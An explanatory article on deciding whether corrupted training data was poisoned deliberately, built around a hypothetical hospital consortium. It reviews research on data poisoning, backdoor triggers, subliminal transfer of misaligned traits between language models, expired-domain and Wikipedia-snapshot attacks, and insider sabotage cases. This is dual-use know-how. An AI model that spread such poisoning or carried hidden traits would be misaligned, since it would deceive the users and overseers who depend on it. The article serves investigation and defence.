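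E[ sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ ], with γ = 0.5,

where ℓ is the loss on a record and E is the average over all records. Whenever a record's loss falls below 0.5, the sign changes and training pushes it back up. The records that the model learns fastest still tend to end up below the threshold, and the method isolates the 1% with the lowest loss.

Randomly mislabelled records tend to behave in the opposite way. In *Metadata Archaeology*, Siddiqui, Rajkumar and colleagues (2022) prepared sets of 250 images of known types, such as typical images, unusual ones and images with random labels. They trained a model on these together with the rest of ImageNet and recorded the loss on each image after every epoch. The model learned the typical images fastest and those with random labels slowest.

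The method compares the loss curve of an image of unknown type with those of images whose types are known, then assigns it the most common type among the 20 closest matches. It was correct about 82% of the time with four types and about 78% with six. Siddiqui and colleagues warn that it fails when different types have similar curves. The method is well suited to hidden data because an enclave could compare the curves and release only the number of images of each type.

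Slow learning alone doesn't distinguish a wrong label from a rare case. Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, also measured how quickly a model forgets what it has learned. They split the training data in two, trained a model on the first half until it had learned every label, then continued training it on only the second half. The forgetting time of a record from the first half is the epoch after which the model never again predicts the record's original label.

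The model soon forgot most of the randomly mislabelled records but forgot rare records slowly. On CIFAR-10 with 10% random label errors, learning time had an AUC of 0.740 and forgetting time 0.938. The AUC is the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen mislabelled record as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model's average confidence in each label during the first round of training scored slightly higher than forgetting time, at 0.947. Forgetting time also depends on the learning rate. The model may forget nothing at a very low rate and almost everything at a very high one.

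This could help the mining hospital, whose correctly labelled images the model might learn slowly but also forget slowly. However, the rare records in Maini and colleagues' theoretical analysis have little in common with the other groups, whereas silicosis can resemble pneumonia. Further training on other hospitals' pneumonia cases might therefore make the model quickly forget the miners' correct labels.

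Both studies used random labels, which real mistakes rarely resemble. Wei and colleagues found that models memorise people's mistakes more readily than artificial ones, so honest errors may be harder to pick out than the random ones in these studies.

### Why models also learn natural shortcuts early

Early learning is not strong evidence of poisoning, because models quickly learn natural shortcuts as well as planted patterns. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (Murali, Puli and colleagues, 2023) shows this for shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the task.

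Researchers have measured how many layers a model needs to classify an image. At each layer, they classified the image according to the training images with the most similar internal representations, and noted the layer after which the answer stopped changing. An image classified in the first few layers is easy for the model. If many X-rays of a disease that doctors find hard to recognise are easy for the model, it may be using a shortcut.

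One of their models looked for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which shows up on the X-ray. After a single epoch, many images were already easy for the model, and maps of the areas it relied on highlighted drains and other irrelevant details. Its AUC was 0.94 when the ill patients had a drain and 0.74 when they did not. In two other datasets, most of the ill and healthy patients came from different sources, and signs of a shortcut appeared by the second epoch.

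The model learned the drains early because they were easier to recognise than a collapsed lung, though nobody had planted them to mislead it. In a simpler experiment, Murali and colleagues placed one picture above another, with the upper one as the shortcut. When the upper picture was easier to classify, the models relied on it, and their accuracy fell to about 50% in most cases once the researchers removed it. The models largely ignored the upper picture when it was harder to classify, and their accuracy stayed above 98%.

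*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) adds theoretical evidence by proving, for a simple learning problem, that a shortcut always comes to dominate the real signal if its correlation with the label is as strong as possible. The proof does not apply directly to Hospital C's marker, which has a weaker correlation. But how fast a model learns a feature seems to depend on how easily that feature predicts the label, whether it is a chest drain, a scanner's stamp or a planted trigger.

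### What the losses would show for Hospital C

Of the images with C's marker, 95% are labelled "clear". If the model learns early to predict "clear" from the marker, its loss should fall quickly on both the 220 marked images that C wrongly labelled "clear" and the 160 that C correctly labelled "clear". The other 20 marked images are correctly labelled "pneumonia", which contradicts this shortcut, so the model should learn them late.

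A method that treats late learning as a sign of a wrong label would then flag the 20 correct "pneumonia" labels among the marked images and miss the 220 wrong ones. These predictions are uncertain because the marked images make up only 0.2% of the pool, compared with 10% in the experiments by Li and colleagues, and models learn a smaller amount of poison more slowly.

Forgetting might not reveal the 220 errors either. A random split would leave about half of them in the second part of the data, where they would reinforce the same mistake. Investigators could use only the other four hospitals' images for the second part, but those images don't have the marker, so training on them might not correct what the model had learned about it.

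### Which explanations the signals can separate

None of these experiments compared all eight rival explanations. The table shows what their results suggest about each one.

| Explanation | Accumulated updates | When the model learns the records |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate poisoning | Steady push towards one error, perhaps too small to notice | Usually early if there is a trigger |
| Tampering by an insider or intruder | Same as deliberate poisoning | Same as deliberate poisoning |
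| Innocent carrier | Same as deliberate poisoning | Same as deliberate poisoning |
| Low-effort fabrication | Steady push if every label is the same, little push if labels are random | Late if labels are random |
| Label noise | Little steady push if errors are scattered | Often late |
| Sampling bias | Steady push towards diagnoses that are too common in the sample | Early if the selection creates a shortcut |
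| Distribution shift | Steady push in an unusual direction | Late for rare patients, early if a scanner's mark predicts the diagnosis |
| Careless collection | Same as deliberate poisoning if the fault is systematic | Early if a mark predicts the wrong label |

The signals are most useful for separating scattered errors from systematic ones. If the model learned C's wrong labels early, ordinary label noise and random guessing would be less likely causes. The cause could still be sabotage by C's managers, an intruder, poisoned images from elsewhere or a faulty import program.

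An approved test of the labels could narrow these down further. The enclave could calculate the share of marked images that have any other diagnosis recorded, such as an enlarged heart, and compare it with the share for similar patients at C. If the other diagnoses are missing too, a general fault or careless work becomes more likely than an attack on the pneumonia labels.

A change in a contributor's updates between training rounds could also be evidence about its conduct. A fault in a fixed set of records should affect every round in which the contributor trains on them. If C's updates pushed the model towards the error for ten rounds and then stopped, although its data had stayed the same, then C's training process or the updates it sent must have changed. The attackers in the MUD-HoG experiments never paused, so those results can't show how reliable this sign would be. Investigators would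 also need proof from outside the updates that C had not replaced or corrected any records in the meantime.

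## Records, conduct and outside interference

Proof of that kind has to come from outside the training data, for example from Hospital C's logs, archive or staff messages. The same is true of most evidence of what a contributor knew and wanted. A saboteur has to decide what to change and find a way to change it, and may also tell someone. Each of these steps can leave a trace.

A contributor acts with knowledge if it is aware that its data are wrong, and with purpose if it wants the model to misbehave. A data manager who notices the blank reports but sends the images anyway to meet the next day's deadline has knowledge without purpose.

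A recent American case depended on a similar distinction. 香港01's *前Google工程師「盜取AI商業機密」回中國創業被判監 成美國首例* describes a former Google engineer who copied more than 500 confidential files to his private cloud account. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of trade-secret theft and economic espionage, but the judge later threw out the espionage counts. The prosecution had proved that he took the files for his own business, but not that he knew he was acting for the Chinese government. He had also arranged for an intern to swipe his badge so that he would seem to be in the office, which suggests he had something to hide but doesn't show whom he was working for.

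### How chat messages defeated a claim of accident

A Beijing court had to decide whether an engineer had destroyed training data by mistake. 华龙网's *员工为干私活腾空间用代码17小时删光公司89TB数据，被判赔20.4万元* (2026) reprints an account of the case from the Chinese prosecutors' newspaper.

The engineer, surnamed Wang, worked in a technology company's short-drama department. In the summer of 2024 the department moved its files to a new computer cluster and told its staff three times to take their data off the old one. Wang confirmed that he had received the messages. On 3 September he logged in to the old cluster with a password that still worked and opened a folder belonging to the games department. He entered a command that deletes everything in a folder without a confirmation prompt, then went home. The command ran for more than 17 hours and deleted 89 terabytes, including models and their training data.

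Wang said he thought the company had abandoned the cluster and that he didn't know other departments still kept data there. The command would have been the same either way, so prosecutors searched his phone. They found that he had been using the company's computers to train models for an acquaintance outside the company. He had told this person about someone who lost his job for running a task on company resources, and on the morning of the deletion they had discussed changes to a model. The prosecutors concluded that he had deleted the files to make room for his private work. In March 2026 the court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and his appeal failed in June.

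The messages show that Wang knew his private work was forbidden, and they supply a motive for clearing space. They do not directly show that he knew the games department still needed its files, although he had opened the department's folder before deleting the files. Even on the prosecutors' account, he wanted storage space and had no particular wish to ruin the models.

City News Service's *Worker Fired for Using AI at Work Wins 46,000 Yuan* describes another Beijing case, in which an insurance company dismissed a woman for uploading a spreadsheet to an outside AI tool. The company's rules applied only if she intended to leak information, and the judges found no such intent. The company had never banned such tools, and her managers had recommended them. Before investigators treat a breach of the consortium's rules as suspicious, they should check whether anyone had told C's staff about them.

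### From the archive to the submitted copy

For Hospital C, investigators first need to find out when the 220 labels became wrong. Hospitals remove patients' names and often convert images before sharing them, so the archived files will rarely match the submitted copy exactly. A better check than comparing the two directly is to repeat C's documented preparation steps on the archived images and compare the results with what C sent, with a separate comparison for the labels.

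Suppose the archive now contains the correct diagnosis for all 220 images. This casts suspicion on C, but the reports may have arrived after C exported the data, in which case nobody changed a correct label. The report dates can settle this. If a report with the diagnosis "pneumonia" was already in the archive on the day of the export, something replaced that diagnosis before the data reached the consortium.

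The program that prepared the data may show what caused the false labels. It might contain the rule "if the report is blank, write 'clear'", which is careless but easy to understand. A rule such as "if the image comes from this machine and the report mentions pneumonia, write 'clear'" is very hard to explain innocently, because it looks up the correct diagnosis in order to replace it. A programmer might have written it to test whether the consortium's checks would catch false labels, then forgotten to remove it, but there should then be some trace of the test.

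Programmers usually keep earlier versions of their code, with a name and date for each change. In Git, the most widely used system for this, people can set the name and date themselves, so the server's log of when it received the change is better evidence. If an AI assistant wrote the rule, investigators should also look at what the programmer asked it to do.

An edit log can also show selective editing. Someone who opened 220 pneumonia cases one at a time over three evenings and changed only that diagnosis must have chosen them. The choice might still be honest if C had asked a doctor to correct what it believed were false diagnoses of pneumonia from one ward. There should then be a written request, and the doctor would probably also have corrected some pneumonia cases that had been missed. If all 220 labels changed in the same second, a program changed them, and investigators still need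 to find out who wrote it and why.

### Timing, trial batches and warnings

People who know when an inspection will take place can prepare for it. Suppose C sent its marked images in 20 batches, ten of which contained wrong labels, and the consortium had announced that it would inspect five. If the wrong labels had nothing to do with the inspections, the chance that all five inspected batches would be free of them is

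C(10, 5) / C(20, 5) = 252 / 15,504 = 1.6%,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k batches from n. Such a pattern would suggest that someone prepared the inspected batches differently. But a hospital with careless habits would also take more trouble over work that it expected someone to check. The timing is therefore better evidence that C knew about a quality problem than that it wanted to harm the model.

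An attacker also has a reason to send a small trial batch, because the number of poisoned records a backdoor needs is hard to predict. Honest contributors send trial batches too, often because the consortium asks for them, so C's conduct after the trial is more informative. If its staff pasted the marker onto other X-rays and ran them through the shared model, they at least suspected that the marker had an effect. They might have been investigating a fault they had noticed, but then they should have reported it before sending the main batch.

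A warning makes it harder for a contributor to claim ignorance. Suppose the consortium told C in March that many marked images had wrong labels, and C's April batch had the same fault. The message may have gone to someone who had left the hospital, or C may have prepared the April batch in February. C may also have tried and failed to correct the program, but the code's history should then show the attempt. If the data manager acknowledged the warning and sent the next batch unchanged, C was at least reckless, though it may not have wanted to damage the model.

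### Who gains from the error

People can easily find a motive once they look for one, so a gain from the particular error is stronger evidence than a general motive. If C sells diagnostic software, it might gain from the failure of a competing model, but so would every other seller. Here the error affects X-rays with the marker. If the marker comes from C's own machine, C's patients are most at risk, which counts against a plan by its managers unless they never intended to use the model.

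A motive that explains the error may also have nothing to do with the model. Hospitals often monitor how many patients catch pneumonia on their wards. A ward manager might change diagnoses to improve these figures, and the false labels might then reach the consortium with the rest of the data. The manager would have falsified medical records on purpose, but this would not be deliberate poisoning, because he was not trying to make the model misbehave.

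### Concealment and cooperation

Deleting logs after the consortium starts asking questions is suspicious, but the person who wrote the faulty import program may also do it to hide his mistake and protect his job. Many organisations also delete logs automatically, perhaps after 90 days, and privacy rules can require them to erase patients' data. Investigators should check whether the deletion followed the usual schedule, and whether the person responsible already knew someone wanted the logs.

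American civil courts apply a similar test. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can presume that lost electronic information was unfavourable to the party that lost it only if that party intended to keep it from the other side. Even proof of that intent would show only that C wanted to hide something, and C might have been hiding negligence rather than poisoning.

Prompt disclosure is some evidence of good faith, especially if C reports the fault before anyone has noticed it. A saboteur would usually have no reason to report it, since he wants the backdoor to remain in the model. Once tracing has begun, disclosure is weaker evidence, because a guilty contributor may expect investigators to find the fault anyway. Full cooperation is more reliably useful because it gives investigators the archive, logs and messages, whatever C's reasons for handing them over. But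 C's cooperation is weak evidence of any individual employee's good faith. C's managers may cooperate fully because they don't know that a technician changed the labels.

Refusing to cooperate is ambiguous too. C's lawyers may tell its staff to say nothing, or C may have no right to show outsiders its patients' files. Offering to have an independent expert examine the files under a confidentiality agreement would help show whether privacy is the real concern.

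### What the ByteDance ruling settled

The best-known accusation of sabotage by someone inside an AI project ended without a clear public answer about motive. In 2024 the Chinese technology company ByteDance dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, and sued him. According to Marketing-Interactive's *ByteDance sues former intern for US$1.1m over code attack on model training*, the company told staff that he had maliciously attacked a research team's training tasks in June and July by writing and changing code. It said he did this because he was dissatisfied with how resources were allocated. Company insiders said he at first denied wrongdoing and blamed another intern. ByteDance also rejected online claims that the damage had affected more than 8,000 processors and cost tens of millions of dollars.

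The outcome became widely known in October 2026. The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit all his wages, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), which cites a report by Bloomberg, which had seen the ruling. ByteDance had asked for 8 million yuan. Tian now admits that he stopped another intern's program and that this was wrong, but says he did it to free computing power for other researchers. He called it a "vigilante act".

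Both sides therefore agree that he interfered on purpose. They disagree about why, though both explanations involve a quarrel over computing power. A breach of contract claim does not generally require proof of malice, and the press accounts of the ruling do not mention a finding on his motive. The lower sum doesn't establish his motive either, since a court can award less when a company proves less damage. IT之家's *挑战李飞飞* adds that ByteDance did not respond to questions about the dismissal.

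The case is also a limited guide to data poisoning, because the reported interference was with code and running programs. It does illustrate how an admission can settle who did something but leave the purpose in dispute.

### What attestation and signatures prove

Some questions of fact can be settled in advance with cryptography. When an enclave produces an attestation, the processor computes a hash of the program it has loaded. A hash is a short string that changes if even one character of the original changes. The enclave can add hashes of the data it received and the model it produced, and a key protected by the hardware signs the result:

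σ = Sign_k( H(program), H(data), H(model), r )

Here H is the hash function, k is the signing key, and r is a random number chosen by the person checking, so that nobody can reuse an old attestation. A valid signature σ is strong evidence that this program processed these data and produced this model. C can also sign a hash of everything it submits, so that C can't plausibly claim later that the consortium altered its labels, and the consortium can't blame C for records it never signed.

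Neither signature shows whether the labels are correct. C's signature shows only that someone used C's key. If a server automatically signs every outgoing batch with that key, anyone who can change the labels before signing can get C's signature on them. Giving each employee a separate key narrows down who signed a batch, provided nobody shares or steals a key.

Signatures are more useful if C starts making them early. It could sign a hash of its archive every night and leave the signed hash with an outside party. If the labels were correct in the archive signed on Monday and wrong in the submission signed on Thursday, they changed between those two signings. Investigators would then have only a few days of logs to search, though they would still have to find out who changed the labels and why.

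Attestation also depends on the hardware. *TEE.fail* (2025) describes a device, built for less than $1,000, that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The researchers used it to extract attestation keys from recent Intel systems, which would let an attacker forge attestations. On an AMD system, they recovered signing keys that a program was using inside a protected virtual machine. The attack requires physical access to the server, so a consortium should consider whose building the server is in.

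### Poisoned web pages

A contributor may have passed on poison without knowing it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows how easily this can happen. Many large image collections are only lists of web addresses with captions, and users download the images themselves. Some of the addresses are on domains whose registration has since lapsed. Anyone can buy such a domain and put different images there, so a person who downloads the collection today may get images its compilers never saw. The researchers estimated that for $60 they could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two widely used collections.

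Their second attack exploits the predictable schedule on which Wikipedia publishes downloadable copies of its articles. An attacker can insert false text just before the copying program reaches an article, and the text stays in the copy even if an editor removes it from the website minutes later. The researchers estimated that, without further precautions, an attacker could have altered 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles this way.

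They recommended that compilers publish a hash of each image, so that users can check whether it has changed. The hashes also help in an investigation. If C's copy of a public image doesn't match the published hash, and the domain changed owners before C downloaded it, C is probably an innocent carrier. Other people who downloaded the collection after the sale should then have the same altered image. A mismatch alone proves little, because websites often resize or compress their images.

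Some people now spread such material openly. In January 2026 an anonymous group launched a project called Poison Fountain. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quotes its statement of purpose: "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". The project provides links to faulty data and asks website owners to hide the links in their pages, where programs that collect training data will follow them. A member told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the data consist of computer code with logic errors and other bugs.

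The organisers' purpose is therefore clear, although their identities are unknown. A site owner who adds the links has probably read the statement and shares the aim, but a company that later collects code from the site may know nothing about it, because the statement is on the project's website and need not accompany the code. A programmer's honest mistakes can look much like this code, so someone who finds it in a training set cannot easily tell where it came from.

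Some people feed false text to web scrapers mainly to protect their websites from unwanted traffic, rather than to damage a model. *Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine* (Alden, 2026) describes software that generates nonsense for scrapers. Its users hope to make collecting text from their websites so unprofitable that companies stop, though the nonsense might still end up in a training set.

Nobody has shown how much harm Poison Fountain has done. Landymore notes that AI companies may be able to filter out its data. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* suggests that specialised systems in hospitals and banks may be more vulnerable, because they often rely on narrower datasets and have fewer security checks.

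To clear a contributor, investigators need the address and download time of each suspicious record, and the contributor's saved copy. Visiting the address again may not help, since Poison Fountain is advertised as a practically endless stream of data and the same link may return something else. Investigators should also ask whether the contributor used the data in its own systems. A company that trained its own model on the faulty code probably did not know about the faults. If the company removed the code from its own data but still sent it to the consortium, investigators should ask it to explain why.

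### Did Russian websites seed false claims in chatbots?

Even when someone deliberately publishes false claims, that material may not be the reason a model repeats them. Researchers dispute this point in the case of the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin sources in dozens of languages. The network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024 but has few human readers. Some researchers therefore suspect that it is really aimed at AI systems, a practice they call "LLM grooming".

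NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested this in March 2025. It took 15 false claims that the network had spread and put each to ten chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 151 of the 450 answers (34%), debunked it in 217 (48%) and gave no information in 82 (18%). They linked directly to the network's articles in 56 answers.

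Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disagreed in *LLM grooming or data voids?*, arguing that chatbots cite the network when reliable pages on a subject are missing. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok about general subjects, such as supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and very specific ones, such as alleged NATO facilities in particular Ukrainian towns. If the network had influenced the models broadly, its claims should have appeared in answers to both kinds of question. Only 5% of the answers repeated false claims, and 8% cited the network's sites, mostly with a warning that the claims were disputed. These citations were concentrated on subjects that established news organisations had hardly covered.

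The two percentages for false claims, 34% and 5%, are not directly comparable. Two thirds of NewsGuard's prompts assumed the false claim or asked for help spreading it, which tends to produce more false answers. The critics also objected that NewsGuard had counted some cautious answers as repeating the claim. Their own study used fewer chatbots and different subjects, which could have made the problem look smaller.

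The critics have the better evidence about the cause, because they compared subjects with and without reliable coverage. A smaller example supports their explanation. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a writer who published an invented ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating it. Nobody else had written about the subject, so a single page was enough. The speed suggests that the chatbots found the page through a web search rather than learned it in training. The same could be true of many of the links to the Pravda network.

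But missing pages do not make the network's conduct innocent. Someone who wanted to influence chatbots would do well to choose subjects that nobody else covers, so both explanations can be true. NewsGuard quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, as saying that spreading Russian narratives could change AI worldwide. That is a clear statement of purpose, but Dougan is not known to run the Pravda network. Investigators would need the network's internal instructions or messages to establish its own purpose, and questioning chatbots cannot replace them.

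### Hidden traits in data written by a model

A contributor can also pass on a fault that no one would find by reading the data. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the numbers in the required format and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on them. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

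Harmful traits spread in the same way. A teacher model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code generated lists of numbers, and the researchers removed any with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the filtered lists gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers.

The effect was strong only when teacher and student started from the same or a closely related model. A simplified version of the researchers' proof explains why. Let θ be the parameters that both models start with, and let the teacher's be θ + εd, where d is the direction of the change that gave it the trait and ε is small. For an input x, let J(x) describe how the model's output changes with its parameters. The teacher's output then differs from the original by about εJ(x)d. If the student takes one small training step to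 reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by

s = ηε E[ J(x)ᵀ J(x) ] d,

where η is the learning rate and E is the average over the inputs. Multiplying by d gives

s · d = ηε E[ |J(x)d|² ] ≥ 0.

A square is never negative, so the student can't move away from the trait, whatever the inputs are about. The same parameter change may have an entirely different effect in a model with a different starting point.

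Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, traced most of the subliminal learning effect to a few places in the text where teachers with different preferences would have written different words or numbers. Leaving these places out of training mostly removed the effect, and rephrasing the prompts usually suppressed it. *Phantom Transfer* (2026), however, presents a deliberate attack based on subliminal learning that works across different models. It succeeded even after another model had rewritten every example.

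Suppose a hospital uses a language model to write practice reports for the consortium. If the model has a hidden trait, doctors could read every report and find nothing wrong. Investigators would need to know which model wrote the reports, what instructions it received and whether it is related to the consortium's model. They could also have an unmodified copy of the same model write similar reports, train on those instead and see whether the trait disappears. If it does, that would point to the model that wrote the original reports. The hospital would still be innocent unless it had known about the trait or put it there. Having read about subliminal learning would not show that the hospital knew this particular model was affected.

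### Intruders, employees and attempts to frame a contributor

In both the Wang and ByteDance cases, the organisation said that one of its own people had acted against it. Someone at Hospital C could also have acted against the hospital, or an outside intruder could have changed the labels.

Log-ins from an unfamiliar place or at a strange hour may point to an intruder, but staff also travel and work at night. Investigators should check whether the account's owner could have been using it at the time, and whether it was used for anything else the owner had no reason to do. C might falsely blame a hacker, but the claim is more believable if C's security staff recorded the break-in before investigators traced the problem to C.

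An employee's log-in shows which account was used, and perhaps who used it, but not who gave the orders. Messages from a manager, an unusual bonus or an instruction to skip the normal review would suggest that the employee acted for C. If the employee hid the changes from colleagues and had quarrelled with the hospital, C is more likely to be a victim. C may still have been careless, as Wang's employer arguably was when it left his old password active.

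Finally, someone may have wanted the blame to fall on C. Shan and colleagues warned that an attacker could stage a misclassification for this purpose, and two later papers make the warning more credible. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) studied systems that pay contributors according to their data's measured influence on a model. Contributors could alter their data to raise their payments by 185% to 643% with one attack and by at least 200% with another. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) showed that whoever trains a model can make chosen training records look more influential than they are, with little effect on the model's accuracy.

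Both studies show that a high score does not prove that a record caused the fault, though neither tried to frame an innocent contributor for poisoning. If one of the other four hospitals runs the training, or competes with C, an independent party should repeat the tracing. A more direct check is to retrain the model without C's 400 marked images. If the retrained model still misses pneumonia when the marker is present, the cause lies at least partly elsewhere.

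Retraining would not expose a rival who had inserted the false labels into C's own data, for instance through a shared labelling service. The 400 images would still be the cause, and C's signature on them would be genuine. Investigators would have to trace the labels back to the service and find out who had access to them.

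## Combining the evidence into a judgement of intent

After examining Hospital C's data, archive and logs, investigators will have several findings, most of which will fit more than one explanation. Someone has to decide how much weight to give each finding and what to conclude from all of them together.

### A proposed score for intent

Abdelmaksoud, Rieck and Abedjan (2025), in *Towards Identifying Intent of Data Errors*, propose to do this with a formula. Their method would start from a table of data in which the errors are already known, and produce four items for each error e:

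⟨f, I(e), C(e), S(e)⟩

Here f is the feature that contains the error, such as a person's income. I(e) is the intent score, an estimate between 0 and 1 of how likely it is that the error was deliberate. C(e), also between 0 and 1, is the causal impact, or how much the error changed a model's prediction. S(e) is an optional description of the type of error, such as "user manipulation", "preprocessing bug" or "noise".

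The intent score combines several rules of thumb, each of which turns one possible sign of manipulation into a number. These are the main ones:

- Incentive: people have more reason to falsify some features than others. A loan applicant gains from overstating income.
- Impact: an error that changes the model's prediction is more suspicious than one that makes no difference.
- Rarity: a very unusual value adds a little suspicion, though it proves nothing by itself.
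- Closeness to the true value: a wrong value that differs from the right one by a single character is probably a slip.
- Effort: people who manipulate data often make the smallest change that gets them a different outcome.

The method then takes a weighted sum,

I(e) = Σ_k w_k h_k(e),

where h_k(e) is the number that rule k gives the error and w_k is the weight of that rule. The weights would change with experience. A rule would gain weight if it gave consistent results on similar errors, and lose weight if it dominated the scores without leading to useful corrections.

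To illustrate the difficulty, Abdelmaksoud and colleagues altered records in Adult Income, an American census dataset that researchers use to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In one record they changed the occupation from protective services to technical support. In another they swapped two digits of the capital gain, turning 2,635 into 6,235. Each change flipped the prediction from below $50,000 to above it. In a third record they turned a high-school graduate into a doctor and changed his country from Mexico to the United States, but the prediction stayed the same.

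The swapped digits look like a typing mistake and the new occupation looks more deliberate, but Abdelmaksoud and colleagues accept that the intent is not obvious. The false doctorate could also be a failed manipulation.

The following weights and scores are invented, since the paper gives none. They show how the sum would work for the two changes that flipped the prediction:

| Rule | Weight | Swapped digits | Changed occupation |
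|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Impact | 0.25 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Rarity | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Distance from the true value | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Effort | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Intent score | | 0.59 | 0.73 |

The formula ranks the two errors sensibly, but only because one rule counts a small change as evidence of a slip. Another rule counts a small, effective change as evidence of strategy, so the swapped digits lose points under the first rule and gain them under the second. The incentive, impact and effort scores also overlap, because all three reflect the fact that the error moved the person across a threshold. Adding them counts that fact three times.

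A score of 0.73 also doesn't mean a 73% chance of intent, because the formula doesn't account for how common manipulation is. If 999 in 1,000 errors are slips, most errors that score 0.73 may well be slips too.

The paper is a research plan and reports no results. No dataset exists in which the errors have reliable labels for intent, so Abdelmaksoud and colleagues plan to insert errors into existing datasets and decide themselves which ones count as deliberate. This would test whether the score matches their own idea of manipulation. They do not seem to have published the results yet.

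The proposal also mainly covers records that people enter about themselves, and it explicitly excludes attacks meant to damage the model. Nobody at Hospital C uses a patient's X-ray to apply for anything, so the rule about incentives would be of little use there.

### How Wikipedia's volunteers judge good faith

The nearest thing to a large dataset labelled for intent comes from Wikipedia, where volunteers review new edits and undo the bad ones. Halfaker and Geiger (2020), in *ORES*, describe a service that uses machine learning to score edits for these volunteers. When its developers asked volunteers what they needed, they learned that the volunteers wanted to respond differently to vandals than to people who were trying to help but had broken a rule or made a mistake. The developers therefore built one model to predict whether an edit was damaging and another to predict whether the editor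 had acted in good faith.

To train these models, volunteers labelled individual edits for damage and for good faith. The labelling program hid the editor's identity to reduce prejudice against certain kinds of editor. A label of "bad faith" is therefore a reader's guess based on the edit alone, and the accuracy of a model trained on these labels is only how well it agrees with those guesses.

Halfaker and Geiger report that the English damage model flagged 412 (55%) of the 743 edits that volunteers had labelled as damaging in a set of 19,445. It also flagged 713 edits that were not damaging, so nearly two thirds of its flags were wrong. At a more sensitive setting, it caught 75% of the damage, and volunteers had to review only 12% of all edits. This saves a great deal of work, and a wrong flag wastes only a few seconds of a volunteer's time, but a wrong accusation against a hospital would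 do far more harm.

Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, wanted to find damaging edits that newcomers had made in good faith, so that volunteers could help those newcomers. It had one model to predict damage and another to predict good faith, but combining them proved difficult. Halfak (2017), in *Lack of intersection between damaging & goodfaith for English Wikipedia*, explains that a search using both models found no such edits at strict settings, perhaps because the good-faith model was very confident only about edits that looked harmless. At looser settings the search returned some edits, and 19 of the 30 that Halfak checked were damaging.

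Contributors sometimes make damaging edits without bad faith. In *Wikibench* (Kuo, Kim and colleagues, 2024), experienced Wikipedia editors chose, labelled and discussed 757 edits. They judged 61% to be damaging and 48% to be in bad faith. Even if every edit in bad faith was also damaging, at least a fifth of the damaging edits were not judged to be in bad faith. The share could be quite different across Wikipedia as a whole, because the participants did not pick edits at random.

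The labels themselves are uncertain. Kuo and colleagues had a group reconsider 90 edits, each usually labelled by a single volunteer. The group reached a different conclusion about intent for 18 edits and about damage for 27. Five other editors, who had not seen either set of labels, then examined the disputed edits and tended to agree with the group.

A more serious problem occurred on Serbian Wikipedia, where the good-faith model was unusable. In Wikimedia Phabricator's discussion *Investigate srwiki goodfaith model, why is it so bad?*, developers and editors reread edits that volunteers had labelled as bad faith and judged more than half of them to be in good faith. Many of the doubtful labels came from one very active volunteer, who may have misunderstood the term. After volunteers relabelled the edits, the number labelled as bad faith fell from 447 to 151, and the new model was one of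 the best of its kind.

Wikipedia's newcomers also suffered from a biased model. Halfaker and Geiger marked every edit in a fixed set as coming from a newly registered or an anonymous user, and an early version of the damage model flagged nearly all of them. A later version, built with a different learning method, could separate good edits from bad ones in spite of these labels, but anonymity still counted against an editor. Marking the editor as anonymous raised one edit's estimated chance of damage from 6.1% to 8.8%.

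The same method can make a comparison fairer. *Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?* (2019) examines edits that people made through Tor, a network that hides a user's location. The study set the good-faith model to treat every edit as a newcomer's. The estimated chance of good faith was then 72.5% for Tor users, slightly above the 70.5% for newcomers but below the 82.8% for registered editors.

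A consortium that uses any intent score could check whether reputation affects it by entering Hospital C's records under another hospital's name. If the score changed, that would show it depends partly on C's reputation. Reputation may be relevant, but investigators should count it openly and only once.

Wikimedia's newer model, Revert-Risk, predicts whether other users will undo an edit and is trained without labels for intent. When Kuo and colleagues tested it on their 757 edits, it ranked a damaging edit above a harmless one 79% of the time, compared with 84% for the older damage model. In one case, a vandal kept undoing an editor's removal of vandalism. Revert-Risk correctly predicted that the editor's change would be undone, but this made a helpful editor look like a vandal. Wikimedia Phabricator describes recent work on a dashboard for moderators with thresholds that allow a 15% false-positive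 rate. The older models remain available but get no new training, according to documentation copied by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

### Bayes' rule and Hospital C

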